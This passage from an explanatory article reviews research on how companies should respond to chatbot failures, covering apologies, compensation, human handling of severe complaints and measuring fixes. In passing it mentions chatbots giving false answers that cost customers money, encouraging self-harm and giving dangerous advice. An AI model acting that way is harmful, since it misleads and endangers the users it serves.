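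There is less evidence on compensation. Ashktorab and colleagues cite earlier research in which compensation alone gave more immediate satisfaction, while an apology with an explanation did more for trust. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's laboratory study with robots, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found that denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation. Customers who have lost money because of a chatbot's false answer still need that money back, even if the company apologizes.

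A person should probably handle complaints about serious harm. *Is a Chatbot More Effective?* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,875 Chinese participants on service failures such as luggage damaged at a hotel. After severe failures, participants were more forgiving when a human responded than when a chatbot did. After minor failures, this was true only if the customer had suffered something like rudeness rather than a practical loss. The experiments did not involve anything as serious as encouragement of self-harm, so they are a weak guide to the worst incidents.

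### Reputation can recover before the system does

Customers' opinion of a company depends on more than whether its system works. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot completed the booking in every version, yet satisfaction differed by up to 2.1 points. In the airline experiment, a few kind words improved the company's reputation without any change to the chatbot. Even an imperfect repair may help. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which people trusted a robot more when it attempted one than when it did nothing.

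Fewer complaints and more favorable press coverage are poor evidence that a fix worked. A company needs to measure harmful replies directly and keep measuring them after the public loses interest.

Apologies and explanations also seem to become less effective when failures keep happening. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) summarises research in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. When a system showed that it had improved, however, people ended up trusting it more than they had at the start. For a company like xAI, which had to explain three incidents in five months, publishing test results would probably do more to restore trust than another apology.

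Protecting a reputation can also conflict with protecting users. Jenkins, Steffel and Fombelle (2026) found in *When Apologizing to Customers Hurts More Than It Helps* that apologising to customers who hadn't noticed a problem reduced their satisfaction, trust and repeat business. Their research included a large field study with a food delivery firm. Staying silent about a slightly late pizza does little harm, but a company still has to warn customers who received dangerous advice without noticing, even if it loses their business.
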